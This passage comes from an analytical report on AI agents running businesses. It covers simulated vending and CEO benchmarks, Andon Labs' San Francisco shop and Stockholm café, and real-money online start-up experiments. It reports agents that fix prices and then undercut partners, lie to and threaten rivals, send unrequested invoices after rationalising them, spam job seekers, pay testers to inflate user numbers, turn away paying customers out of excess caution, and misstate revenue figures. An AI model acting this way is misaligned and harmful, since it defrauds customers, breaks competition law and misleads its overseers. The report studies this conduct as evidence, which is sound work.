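Real companies also face rivals that respond to them. In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Andon Labs' test, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. In a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed on a busy San Francisco street. They used pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

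All three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. If customers always chose the cheapest of the three machines, Sol would make 64 cents on every bottle sold on the street instead of 65 cents on a third of them, nearly tripling its profit until the others reacted.

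Under US law, the agreement to fix prices would be a crime, and managers at a real company can go to prison for it. Charging a cent less than a competitor is legal. In the simulation, an agent loses nothing by fixing prices unless a rival breaks the agreement.

Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. (Vending Times reported Opus 5 as the leader with $11,182, but that is its average from the test without rivals.) Sol averaged $9,619 in that test, so competition seems to have reduced both leaders' totals considerably, though one round is too little evidence to say by how much.

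Other models have behaved in similar ways. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that its successor, Opus 4.8, joined cartels less often and showed none of the deception Andon Labs had seen in earlier models, but also made less money. Some high scores may therefore depend on conduct a real company could not risk. However, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier misbehaviour, and Fable 5's score was mediocre, so dishonesty evidently doesn't guarantee profits.

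In CEO Arena, Yan and colleagues measured how an agent's success affects its rivals by running the same market twice, once with the agent in charge of a company and once with the fixed rule in its place. With Sol in charge, the company earned about $132,000 more than under the rule, while its seven rivals together earned $221,000 less. With GPT-6 Astra in charge, the company earned $116,000 more, and its rivals' combined result improved by $350,000.

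Sol spent more on marketing and factory capacity and appears to have taken customers from its rivals. With Astra in the market, the rivals saved more by cutting their spending than they lost in sales. A company's owners would be happy with either agent. But each score also depends on the opponents, most of which were losing money. An agent that does well against Doubao Seed 1.8 might struggle against an established retailer with loyal customers and cheaper suppliers.

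### How far the results vary

The main tests differ in size, in the number of attempts and in whether the headline figure is an average or a best run.

| Test | Starting cash and length | What the agent must work out | Rivals | Results per model | Top score for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | $1 million, 500 days | What customers want | One, which raises customers' expectations | 3 | $12.63 million, best run |
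| Vending-Bench 2 | $500, one year | Which suppliers to trust | None | 5 | $15,515, average |
| YC-Bench | $200,000, one year | Which clients to avoid | None | 3 | $1.27 million, average |
| CEO Arena | $500,000, 500 days | Demand, and rivals' plans | Seven companies | 24 | $116,940 gain, average |

CEO-Bench's headline figures make agents look more reliable than they were. Sol's best run made more than $10 million, but its other two runs went bankrupt around day 190, even though all three used the same random seed. The owner of a real company can't run it three times and keep the best result.

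CEO Arena gives better evidence of consistency because it has 24 results for each agent. GPT-6 Astra and Sol never went bankrupt, and both stayed profitable on average when Yan and colleagues repeated part of the experiment. Qwen's small average profit turned into a loss in one of the repeats. Across all agents, 145 of the 216 companies had negative scores, but only 16 went bankrupt.

Unreliability matters less for this forecast than for a company's owner, because only one company has to succeed. If each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance of doing well, the chance that ten attempts would all fail would be less than 2%. But three runs are too few to establish the odds, and real attempts wouldn't be independent, since companies using the same model would tend to make the same mistakes. The successes would also have to be far larger than any in these tests.

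### What a simulator leaves out

CEO-Bench represents a product as a single quality score that rises with spending. Chen and colleagues chose this because they had no reliable way to judge an agent's ideas for changing a product. As a result, the test can't measure whether an agent would think of something people want to buy, which is often the hardest part of starting a company. The test also leaves out fundraising, security and legal compliance.

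Simulated markets don't model how people would react to an AI chief executive. NovaMind's large customers bargain by a formula that moves each counter-offer closer to the most they would pay, whereas a real hospital or bank might refuse to sign until it could meet someone responsible. In Vending-Bench, language models play the suppliers. According to Chen and colleagues, such a supplier can reward an agent for promises that a real one would not believe. An agent could therefore earn part of a good score by talking another model into a discount.

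The simulated staff are even less realistic. YC-Bench's employees never resign, and the agent can't hire or fire anyone. It can look up exactly how productive each person is, which no real manager can do. The tests also include almost none of the meetings that take up most of a large company chief executive's day. The tests are more informative about a small online business than about a corporation with 20,000 workers.

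Agents can also learn the quirks of a simulator instead of how to run a business. Zeng and colleagues warn of this because they intend MiniCorp partly for training. An agent there can return to a saved moment and see what a different decision would have led to, which is impossible in a real company. But if the simulated customers react unrealistically to price cuts, the agent will learn to exploit that reaction and then fail with real shoppers. The researchers try to reduce this problem by checking the simulated market's responses against studies of real markets.

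Low scores can be misleading too, because the harness has a large effect. When Chen and colleagues ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and Sol in Codex, both harnesses designed for programming, the agents took far fewer steps per simulated day and made less money. Agents might therefore do much better with a harness designed for running companies than with the basic one used for the published scores. CEO Arena allows an agent at most 32 replies and an hour of activity for each week's decisions. A real company with millions at stake could let hundreds of agents work on the same question for days and hire people for whatever the agents did badly.

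An AI chief executive could also take over an established company and inherit its customers, suppliers, managers and years of sales records. NovaMind has none of these on its first day. An agent that fails as a founder might therefore still run a stable business adequately, but these tests barely examine that possibility. MMM-Bench uses real money and real websites instead of simulated customers, but it also has agents start new companies.

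## Shops and cafés run by AI agents

In a real shop, customers may try to trick the manager, staff may turn up late, and rent is due even if nothing sells. Anthropic and Andon Labs began testing an agent in these conditions in 2025, and Andon Labs has since opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. These businesses are tiny, but they are the best evidence so far of how an AI runs a physical business and, in the two newer ones, manages human staff.

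### Project Vend

The shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office consisted of a small fridge, some stackable baskets and an iPad for checkout. For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic let Claudius, then running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, decide what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without Claudius being told, also acted as the wholesaler.

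The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius". One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, but Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too. Claudius bought many metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers, Claudius announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

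Claudius did better in the second phase, with newer models, better tools and a rule that it research prices before quoting them. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The business also expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to Anthropic's offices in New York and London. Seymour Cash, the AI "CEO" placed over Claudius, had a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter. In one message, Seymour put sales so far at $2,649.20 but understated the revenue still needed by about $64.

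Seymour cut discounts but approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It refused more than 100, so it must have approved more than 800.

The two agents also missed basic legal problems. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Seymour were both ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to recruit an employee as a security guard, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage. During a vote on what to name the CEO agent, staff convinced Claudius that a colleague called Mihir had been elected CEO. The humans overseeing the project had to give the job back to Seymour.

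Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test both versions of the system in their newsroom. According to the Journal's account, quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 it had agreed to buy for "marketing purposes". It also ordered a live fish and offered to buy stun guns. The machine lost hundreds of dollars.

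The reporters were trying to break the system, and few ordinary customers would spend days doing that. But a company with $1 billion in sales would attract professional fraudsters, who have a stronger motive than the reporters did. Anthropic suspects that many of these failures happened because the models were trained to be helpful, so they did business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the weakness won't necessarily disappear as models get better at arithmetic or planning.

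### Andon Market

For its next test, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, and the shop opened in April 2026. Andon Labs gave Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a company credit card and a budget of $100,000. According to SFist (2026), the only conditions were to spend less than that and make a profit. The founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, did not expect the shop to make much money. But KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months.

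Luna designed the brand, commissioned a mural, hired the staff, and set the prices and opening hours. It stocked the shop with books, candles, prints and games, but was soon ordering far too many candles. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reports that Luna also bought 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the bathroom, mistook them for stock and put them on sale. The pay gap in that headline is more serious, because an employer can face a discrimination claim over it. Luna also explained to NBC why it had chosen a particular brand of tea, then emailed minutes later to say that the shop sold no tea, according to Moneywise.

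By late April the shop had lost about $13,000. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* puts the rent at $7,500 a month and says Luna estimated that the shop needed to make about $500 a day to break even. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reported in August that the balance had dropped to $61,200. In mid-September, after Luna's three months had passed without a profit, an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found about $60,000 left and no other customers in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon.

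The balance probably makes the business look healthier than it is. It fell by only about $1,200 between the August and September reports, although at least one month's rent would have come due in that time. Sales could have covered the difference, but that is unlikely because the shop has so few customers and its revenue is far below its computing costs. Andon Labs is more likely paying some of the bills, such as the rent, from another account. If so, the real loss by September was well above $40,000.

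### How the shop dismissed a worker

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired a worker. Luna had written an employee handbook with an attendance policy around the time the shop opened, but the handbook later dropped out of its memory. The worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no formal action for months. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 adds in *全球首例AI老板炒员工真相* (2026) that Luna once told the worker not to worry too much about being late.

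*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes other ways the worker tested Luna's authority. Luna approved a trip to buy snacks on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the worker went anyway. When the worker announced another trip, Luna wrote "STOP", because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

Andon Labs staff eventually intervened, asking Luna to search its memory for the attendance policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna proposed a written warning. According to 凤凰网, it recommended ending the worker's employment only after the staff prompted it to consider the case further. Humans at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out that recommendation because the company is the worker's legal employer. Luna told the worker and the rest of the team, then rushed to fill the vacancy, recommending a candidate who had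 missed the interview.

Andon Labs raised the question and kept asking after Luna had given a milder answer, so Luna neither started this decision nor made it alone. A human chief executive whose board handled a dismissal this way would reasonably conclude that the board wanted the person dismissed.

Petersson told Business Insider that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. Ynetnews reports that he also blamed Luna's lenient management for the shop's losses, but leniency can't explain much of them. The shop sells almost nothing when it is open, so it loses little by opening late.

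Petersson worries more that models will become too ruthless. He told the magazine Inc. that developers are increasingly training them to be "more ruthless and follow goals", and that people may not want to live with such models if they can fire staff. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, a December 2026 report from the shop, mentions similar alarm among some advocates about "robo-bosses".

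Working for Luna seems relaxed so far. One worker told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had". Felix, a clerk interviewed by IEEE Spectrum and quoted on Slashdot, called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility over time off. But he sometimes ignores its requests to check something in the back room, because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. He said it was "almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that has a checklist. Because Felix can see who is in the shop, while Luna depends on cameras and messages, he has authority over some of what happens there.

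That gap would matter more in a company with thousands of workers. Software can log every late arrival, but for months Luna responded only with warnings and extra training. A better memory would have kept Luna from forgetting the handbook, but it might still not have enforced its own rules, since it preferred a warning even after finding them.

### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on 18 April 2026, managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. According to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Andon Labs told Mona to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details for itself. Human baristas make the coffee and receive Mona's instructions over Slack.

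Mona handled much of the setup well. It arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also advertised a barista job, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, Fortune (2026) reports.

Mona was much worse at routine ordering. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how it bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. To stop fresh tomatoes spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. The baristas started a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see the strangest purchases.

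Some days Mona bought too much bread, and on others it missed the bakery's deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought old orders were dropping out of Mona's context window. A stock list that updated automatically, like the one Anthropic gave Claudius, would help Mona avoid ordering too many gloves, but it would not have helped Mona recognize that eggs can't be fried without a stove.

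By early May the café had taken in about $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of its budget of just over $21,000. Much of the money went on one-time setup costs, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Landymore blamed needless supplies for most of the spending, but this is less plausible, because gloves, napkins and tinned tomatoes could hardly have cost $16,000.

The café had an estimated 50 to 80 customers a day in its first two weeks, many of them curious about the AI, according to Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment*. But *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that by November it was making fewer than 10 sales on most days. On many of those days, Mona's tokens cost as much as the café's revenue or more.

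In the early figures, customers spent roughly $5 to $8 each. If they still spend about that much, 10 sales bring in at most $80, which probably wouldn't pay one barista for the day even if Mona cost nothing to run.

### How much control the agents had

Andon Labs describes its mission as building autonomous organisations "without humans in the loop", according to its page on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator. None of its businesses has clearly reached that point.

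| Business | Who set the goal | Who could overrule the agent | Level of AI direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Both companies, and a human checked every purchase in the second phase | A, through Seymour's title, with most daily choices made by AI |
| Andon Market | Andon Labs | Andon Labs, which approves large purchases and dismissals | A in practice, and possibly B for daily operations |
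| Stockholm café | Andon Labs | Andon Labs, while baristas could object | Possibly B for daily operations |

Level B covers a full financial year, and neither of the newer businesses had been open that long by December 2026. Andon Labs also has not published a full log of who made which decisions. By its own account, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults "the Board" when it gets stuck. But level B weights decisions by the money involved, so small ones, such as ordering greeting cards, count for little.

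Luna's share of Andon Market's spending decisions depends heavily on how the lease is weighted. Humans committed the shop to three years at $7,500 a month, or $270,000. Even if Luna had decided how to spend its entire $100,000 budget, it would have controlled only 27% of the total. Counting only the first year's rent, $90,000, would raise its share to 53%, barely enough for level B. But by September Luna had spent far less than its full budget, and Andon Labs' staff had overruled some of its choices. On either count, the shop probably falls short of level B in its first year. It could do better in a later year, when the lease is no longer a new decision.

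The office shop falls short for a similar reason. Claudius chose the snacks, but humans decided to add a CEO, switch models and open in other cities.

### Bad managers or bad businesses

An agent can lose money because it manages badly or because nobody could run the business at a profit. Selling cubes below cost was plainly the agent's mistake, and so were the eggs and the forgotten bread. Humans caused other problems. Anthropic put its shop in an office where employees could get free drinks. Claudius made this worse by continuing to sell Coke Zero for $3 after a customer pointed out that the fridge next to it was full of free Coke Zero.

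Andon Market's founders left price tags off the goods so that customers would have to ask Luna for prices, according to the Shop! Association, a retail trade group. That makes sense in an experiment about how people deal with AI, but it's a bad way to sell goods.

Luna shares the blame for the shop's weak concept, because Andon Labs let it choose what to sell. It chose gifts that people rarely need and charged high prices for them, including $28 for a mug and $14 for a small amount of pistachios. The shop would have to sell 18 mugs a day to take in $500, before paying for the mugs. A good manager in an expensive location would have looked for products that more passers-by wanted.

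Mona had less freedom, since Andon Labs had already decided that the business would be a café, in a city with plenty of them. The fall from dozens of customers a day to fewer than 10 sales suggests that people came for the novelty and didn't return. The missing sandwiches probably hurt sales too. No one has given a human manager the same café or shop with the same money, so the losses show only that these agents failed to make difficult businesses profitable. The unnecessary orders are better evidence about the agents' judgement than the final balance.

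The computing bill is a problem for a nearly empty café, which pays for an agent that has little to manage. A busy café could easily cover the bill.

Andon Labs answers its critics by saying that models keep getting better at this work. In its launch post for the San Francisco shop, quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, the company said that running vending machines had become "too easy" for the best models. Its founders also told KTVU that they expected AI models in general to improve a lot.

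Project Vend partly supports them. Claudius went from regular losses to mostly profitable weeks in under a year. But Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the instructions over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the models. Newer models also don't always do better. In Andon Labs' simulated vending test, Fable 5 made only about half as much as the older Opus 4.7.

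Luna was still running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August, so its record is weak evidence about the stronger models released since. Putting one of them in charge of the same shop, with the same rent and telephone, would test Andon Labs' claim much better. The lease should run until about spring 2029, which leaves time to test several models.

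## Online businesses run by AI agents

An agent running an online business avoids many of the difficulties that Luna and Mona faced. It has no shop lease or bakery deadline, and if it sells software or documents, it can make the product itself. Tests of online businesses have also used much stronger models than the one running Luna's shop.

### Fifteen start-ups in 77 hours

MMM-Bench began on 30 November 2026, when Andon Labs gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon $1,000 for each of five new businesses. According to Faisal, every business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and its agent could start sub-agents. The agents had to come up with the business ideas, build the websites and find customers. Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit after 77 hours.

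Agents were not allowed to approach strangers to make sales. They had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy, and sell something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. Fable's ideas included energy-code reports for builders who need permits, and funeral programmes made on the day they were ordered.

All 15 businesses lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742.

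| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average spending per business | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $342 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $282 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

The spending figures are revenue plus losses and exclude computing costs. Fable spent about $156 per order and took in an average of $63. Six customers of the energy-report and funeral businesses supplied 94% of its revenue, and its other five orders totaled $44.

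The funeral business had both the highest sales and the largest loss of the 15. Andon Labs lists two sales and a loss of $503. The two sales brought in $338, so the agent must have spent about $841 of its $1,000.

### Why the winner sold nothing

Astra came first because it spent the least, with only $65 per business going to advertising. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten it. Andon Labs wrote that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy".

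That calculation turned out to be right, but 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports Andon Labs' view that Astra based it more on pessimism than on data. Astra advertised too little to learn much about demand. It also interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule too strictly and turned away people who wanted to pay, including a Santa actor who was available in time.

A three-day contest rewards this sort of caution. Suppose an agent spends $200 testing advertisements and finds one that earns $10 a day more than it costs. The business is still $170 behind after three days, breaks even on day 20, and is $400 ahead after 60 days. An agent that never tested advertisements would beat it over three days but lose to it over 60. Winning repeat customers or building a good reputation also costs money early and brings in more later, so a short contest discourages both.

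Fable would rank first by revenue, but an agent could top that ranking by selling products at a loss. A better test would run for several months, or measure what a buyer would pay for the business at the end. Fable's result is more informative than Astra's for a revenue forecast, because Fable at least found some products that strangers would buy.

The gap between the two models is also small. Four more funeral orders at the same average price, with no extra spending, would have put Fable ahead of Astra.

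### Finding customers

All 15 businesses had a website within the 77 hours, but getting people to buy was much harder. Every sale came through Google Ads. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought anything, compared with the roughly 4% that Faisal gives as typical for a business run by humans.

That difference is large enough to explain most of Fable's losses. At a 1.7% conversion rate, eleven sales imply about 650 clicks. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced 26 sales and about $1,640, if the average order stayed the same. Fable spent about $1,710, so it would nearly have broken even before paying for computing and for the work on the extra orders. This gives some support to Andon Labs' conclusion that the best models can't yet run a profitable business by themselves but are getting close.

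Bad luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap. With 11 sales from 650 clicks, Fable's underlying conversion rate is likely between 0.9% and 3%. But the 4% figure may be an unfair comparison, because customers would hesitate to trust a three-day-old website with no reviews, whoever had built it.

Bottleneck Labs, which also tests agents with real money, found that agents may fail even to place an advertisement. In July 2026 it gave GPT-5.6 Sol, under the name Saul, a working iPhone app called GutCheck, a computer, $350 and 24 hours. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* reports that Saul was good at the engineering. It reviewed the cash, users and subscriptions, found parts of the app to improve and made several sound changes to the code. It then sensibly decided that its time was better spent on growth.

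Saul spent most of the day looking for a way to reach people. It couldn't post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site for launching new products, and login errors kept it from advertising through Apple or Meta. Its one clear success came through Jeffrey Roberts, who founded a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome. Saul emailed him to ask whether it could mention the app on the group's forum. Roberts agreed, but the forum's check for automated visitors blocked Saul, so Roberts posted the message himself.

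The app went from 61 to 66 users that day and earned no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447. That figure presumably includes computing costs, because the money in Saul's accounts fell by only $99.50.

For its next experiment, Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each, an unlocked computer, 72 hours and the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Its report, *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), lists no revenue apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. The agents used their tools 27,053 times and got 76 views of paid advertisements, 11 genuine visitors and no users.

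No human would sell much from 76 views either. The experiment shows that the agents rarely managed to advertise, but it is weak evidence of how well they could do it. MMM-Bench is the better test of selling because its agents could buy advertisements that worked.

This problem did not arise in the simulated companies. In CEO-Bench, an agent buys advertising with one instruction, and simulated customers see it. Sol did well there in its best run, but the same model could not open a working advertising account for GutCheck. Websites block automated visitors to keep out spam and fraud, so a more intelligent agent won't necessarily get past these blocks honestly.

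A human could remove some of these obstacles in an afternoon by opening the accounts and proving their identity. The AI would keep nearly all of its authority, because it would still decide what to advertise and how much to spend. Bottleneck Labs was also responsible for some of Saul's trouble. When Saul tried to pay a supplier, the bank's system for issuing virtual cards was broken, and Bottleneck Labs admits it hadn't tested this properly.

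An agent with working accounts still has to persuade people. One agent in the second experiment, running on Qwen 3.8, built CodeProbe, a service that checks publicly available code for problems. A developer called Vinh Nguyen tried it and, in exchange for a free audit, told his followers that he found it useful, but nobody paid for an audit.

### From selling to misconduct

Agents that couldn't find customers honestly sometimes tried other methods. Saul paid $99.50 for 50 people to test GutCheck, mainly to raise the number of users, and set up the offer so that testers had a reason to buy the app. Bottleneck Labs describes this as paying people to buy the product. Saul also sent many emails to people who had signed up to try early versions.

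In the last 12 hours Saul changed the price six times, starting with a discounted plan at $4.99 a year and ending by making the app free. Free apps attract more installations but bring in no subscription revenue. Bottleneck Labs had told Saul to "grow this business as much as possible, now", without saying whether growth meant users or money, and Saul pursued users because they were easier to gain.

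The second experiment had worse cases. Grok 4.5 started a service that rewrote CVs and collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Some replied to its emails asking it to stop, and one complained publicly about getting roughly three a day.

The Qwen agent sent free reports to the owners of the code it had checked. When email companies limited or blocked its messages, it noticed that Stripe, the payment company, emails invoices to customers itself. It then sent 50 invoices, for between $49 and $599 each, to people who had ordered nothing. The invoices totaled $12,350 and were for work the agent had not done. Grok sent another $81 of invoices the same way. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled all the invoices.

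Before sending the invoices, the Qwen agent considered whether they were too aggressive. It concluded that they were "a legitimate sales action" because the recipients had already received a free report. A harness that blocked any invoice without a matching order would have prevented this. An instruction to think about ethics probably would not have, because the agent had already considered the question and found a justification.

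Conduct like this can look worthwhile to an agent with a short deadline. Sending another email takes it almost no effort, and the nuisance falls on the recipient. The average invoice was for $247, so one careless customer could have nearly doubled the agent's starting money. A company meant to last would also have to account for refunds, lawsuits and the risk of losing its payment provider, which an online business can hardly operate without.

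MMM-Bench banned agents from contacting strangers, and Faisal mentions no spam or false invoices. The ban may have helped, but so may the models, which were different and mostly newer. Neon still promised customers things it did not yet have, besides inventing birth dates.

Successful agents can also misbehave. *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (Novak, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that Claude Opus 5 earned more in the simulated vending business than any model it had tested by then, but also lied, threatened rivals and refused refunds. Andon Labs traced some of the dishonesty to training in business skills, which Anthropic had left out of the less profitable Opus 4.8. If that is correct, developers may find it difficult to teach a model to bargain hard without also teaching it to cheat.

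Many agents did too little. Almost every agent in Bottleneck Labs' second experiment spent most of the 72 hours in timed pauses it had set for itself, and one called Muse stayed paused for more than 40 hours without a break. Sol, which had flooded GutCheck's testers with emails in July, sent 20 sales messages for a new web-design service this time and got no reply.

### Businesses that came with customers

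Skyfall AI, the maker of Steve, avoided having to find the first customers by buying businesses that already had some. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), the company announced in July that it planned to spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business, give its AI control of pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and try to double revenue within six months. Humans would only sign the purchase documents, set up the banking and file the taxes.

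By November, Skyfall had bought three small digital businesses. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that monthly revenue at one had risen 127.7%, while another's was 3% lower than when Skyfall bought it. The third was too new to judge. Skyfall supplied these figures itself.

A rise of 127.7% is by far the best result anyone has reported for an agent running a real business, and it would beat the six-month target early. But Skyfall AI gave no dollar amounts in its announcement, so the rise could have been from $1,000 a month to $2,277 or from $1 million to $2.277 million. Skyfall AI also reported the growth "over the last quarter" but said only that Steve had been running the business for more than two months, so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over.

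Skyfall says that revenue at the second business is stable after five years of decline and that new customers are arriving again. This may be true, but the figures don't yet show it. A 3% fall in two months would become a fall of about 17% over a year at the same pace. The old decline could be continuing, unless sales dropped at first and then recovered.

#### How Steve makes decisions

Steve plans with what Skyfall calls a world model, a program that represents how a business's customers, product use, revenue and costs affect one another. Before buying advertisements, for example, Steve can compare a cheap campaign that would attract many visitors with a more expensive one aimed at people who are likely to pay. It estimates the sales and cost of each, and its proposals can include a forecast and a level of confidence. Afterwards, it compares the forecast with the results and adjusts the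 model.

This could help with the weakness that MMM-Bench exposed, since an agent that tracks its wrong forecasts is more likely to learn which advertisements sell. Skyfall had earlier tested leading language models in a theme-park simulator, where human players did several times better. In Skyfall's more modest published example of learning from real customers, Steve tried several versions of its emails to them and kept the ones that worked best.

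Steve can also change its own harness. During a routine website update, a growth agent and an engineering agent kept handing each other the job of publishing the changes, because neither took responsibility for it and one lacked the access to do it. Steve then changed its rules so that a coordinating agent decides what to do when other agents disagree.

Most human companies solve this problem the same way, by giving the two employees a common boss. The new rule determines which agent decides, but it doesn't give any agent the missing access. The coordinating agent still needs information about which of the others can publish a website, or it may assign the task to the one that can't.

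#### What the owner still approves

A part of the harness called the policy engine checks each action before Steve carries it out. It compares the type of decision, the money involved and the effect on customers with rules that the owner has set and that the system has learned. The engine then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, holds it for approval, or blocks it. For instance, an owner might let Steve give refunds of up to $30 by itself and ask to review larger ones.

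The owner also makes the business-critical decisions, so humans have a much larger role than the July plan described. Skyfall has set aside $2 million to buy five more start-ups, which it says Steve will run "completely autonomously", but it hasn't explained how that fits with leaving critical decisions to the owner.

### Few businesses, short tests and interested companies

These experiments cover 26 businesses, and agents had run only two of them for more than a few days when the results came out. Few human founders make a profit in their first 77 hours either. As with the shop and the café, no human ran the same businesses for comparison.

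The timing may also have affected MMM-Bench. It ran at the start of the Christmas season, which probably helped businesses such as Fable's Santa Picked Up, with four sales, but may have raised advertising prices. Bottleneck Labs ran each model only once in its second experiment, so one bad early choice of product could have decided a model's whole result.

The losses would be larger if they included computing costs. Bottleneck Labs spent around $2,800 on computing for seven agents, or about $400 each. If the agents in MMM-Bench cost a similar amount to run, the average business lost about $580 instead of the reported $183.

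The companies behind the tests also have something to gain from the results. Andon Labs wants outside users for Pion, so it would benefit if people thought agents could run a business. That makes its report that all 15 lost money easier to believe. Bottleneck Labs attracts attention when its agents fail spectacularly, but it has published full records of what the agents in its second experiment did, so readers can check whether its examples are typical.

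Skyfall has the strongest reason to report success, because it is promoting Steve and looking for more start-ups to buy. It plans to give each business an invented name and publish a dashboard of its goals, results and decisions. That would reveal more about who decides what than most companies do. But outsiders who can't identify a business can't ask its customers or look up its accounts, so an independent accountant will still need to confirm the revenue figures.

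## How fast a new AI-run company could grow to $1 billion

None of the businesses that AI agents have started has published sales close to $1 million a year, so a new AI-run company would have to grow extremely fast to pass $1 billion in 2029. If it earns *R* dollars in 2026 and grows by the same multiple every year, that multiple must be

*g* = (1,000,000,000 / *R*)^(1/3)

The power is 1/3 because revenue has to grow three times, from 2026 to 2027, then to 2028 and 2029.

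| Revenue in 2026 | Growth per year to earn $1 billion in 2029 | Growth per year to reach a $1 billion run rate in December 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 21.5-fold | 15.6-fold |
| $1 million | 10-fold | 7.7-fold |
| $10 million | 4.6-fold | 3.9-fold |

The target in the last column is easier to reach because it multiplies December's sales by 12, and a fast-growing company sells far more in December than in an average month. Assuming smooth growth, a company that started with $1 million in revenue and grew 7.7-fold a year would reach a $1 billion run rate in December 2029, but its revenue for that year would be only about $460 million, less than half of what the question requires.

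Even $100,000 in first-year revenue is probably a high estimate for the businesses AI agents have started so far. A company that opens in 2027 has one year less to grow than one that opens in 2026. If it earns $1 million in 2027, its revenue must grow about 32-fold in both 2028 and 2029 to reach $1 billion before 2030.

### The fastest-growing companies

Anthropic has come closest to the growth an AI-run start-up would need, and at a much larger size. When it announced a $30 billion funding round, it reported run-rate revenue of $14 billion and said the figure had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years (quoted in Willison 2026). That implies a run rate of at most $14 million three years earlier. InterCapital gives $87 million for January 2024, $1 billion for the end of that year and $9 billion for the end of 2025. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates $80 billion for the end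 of October 2026.

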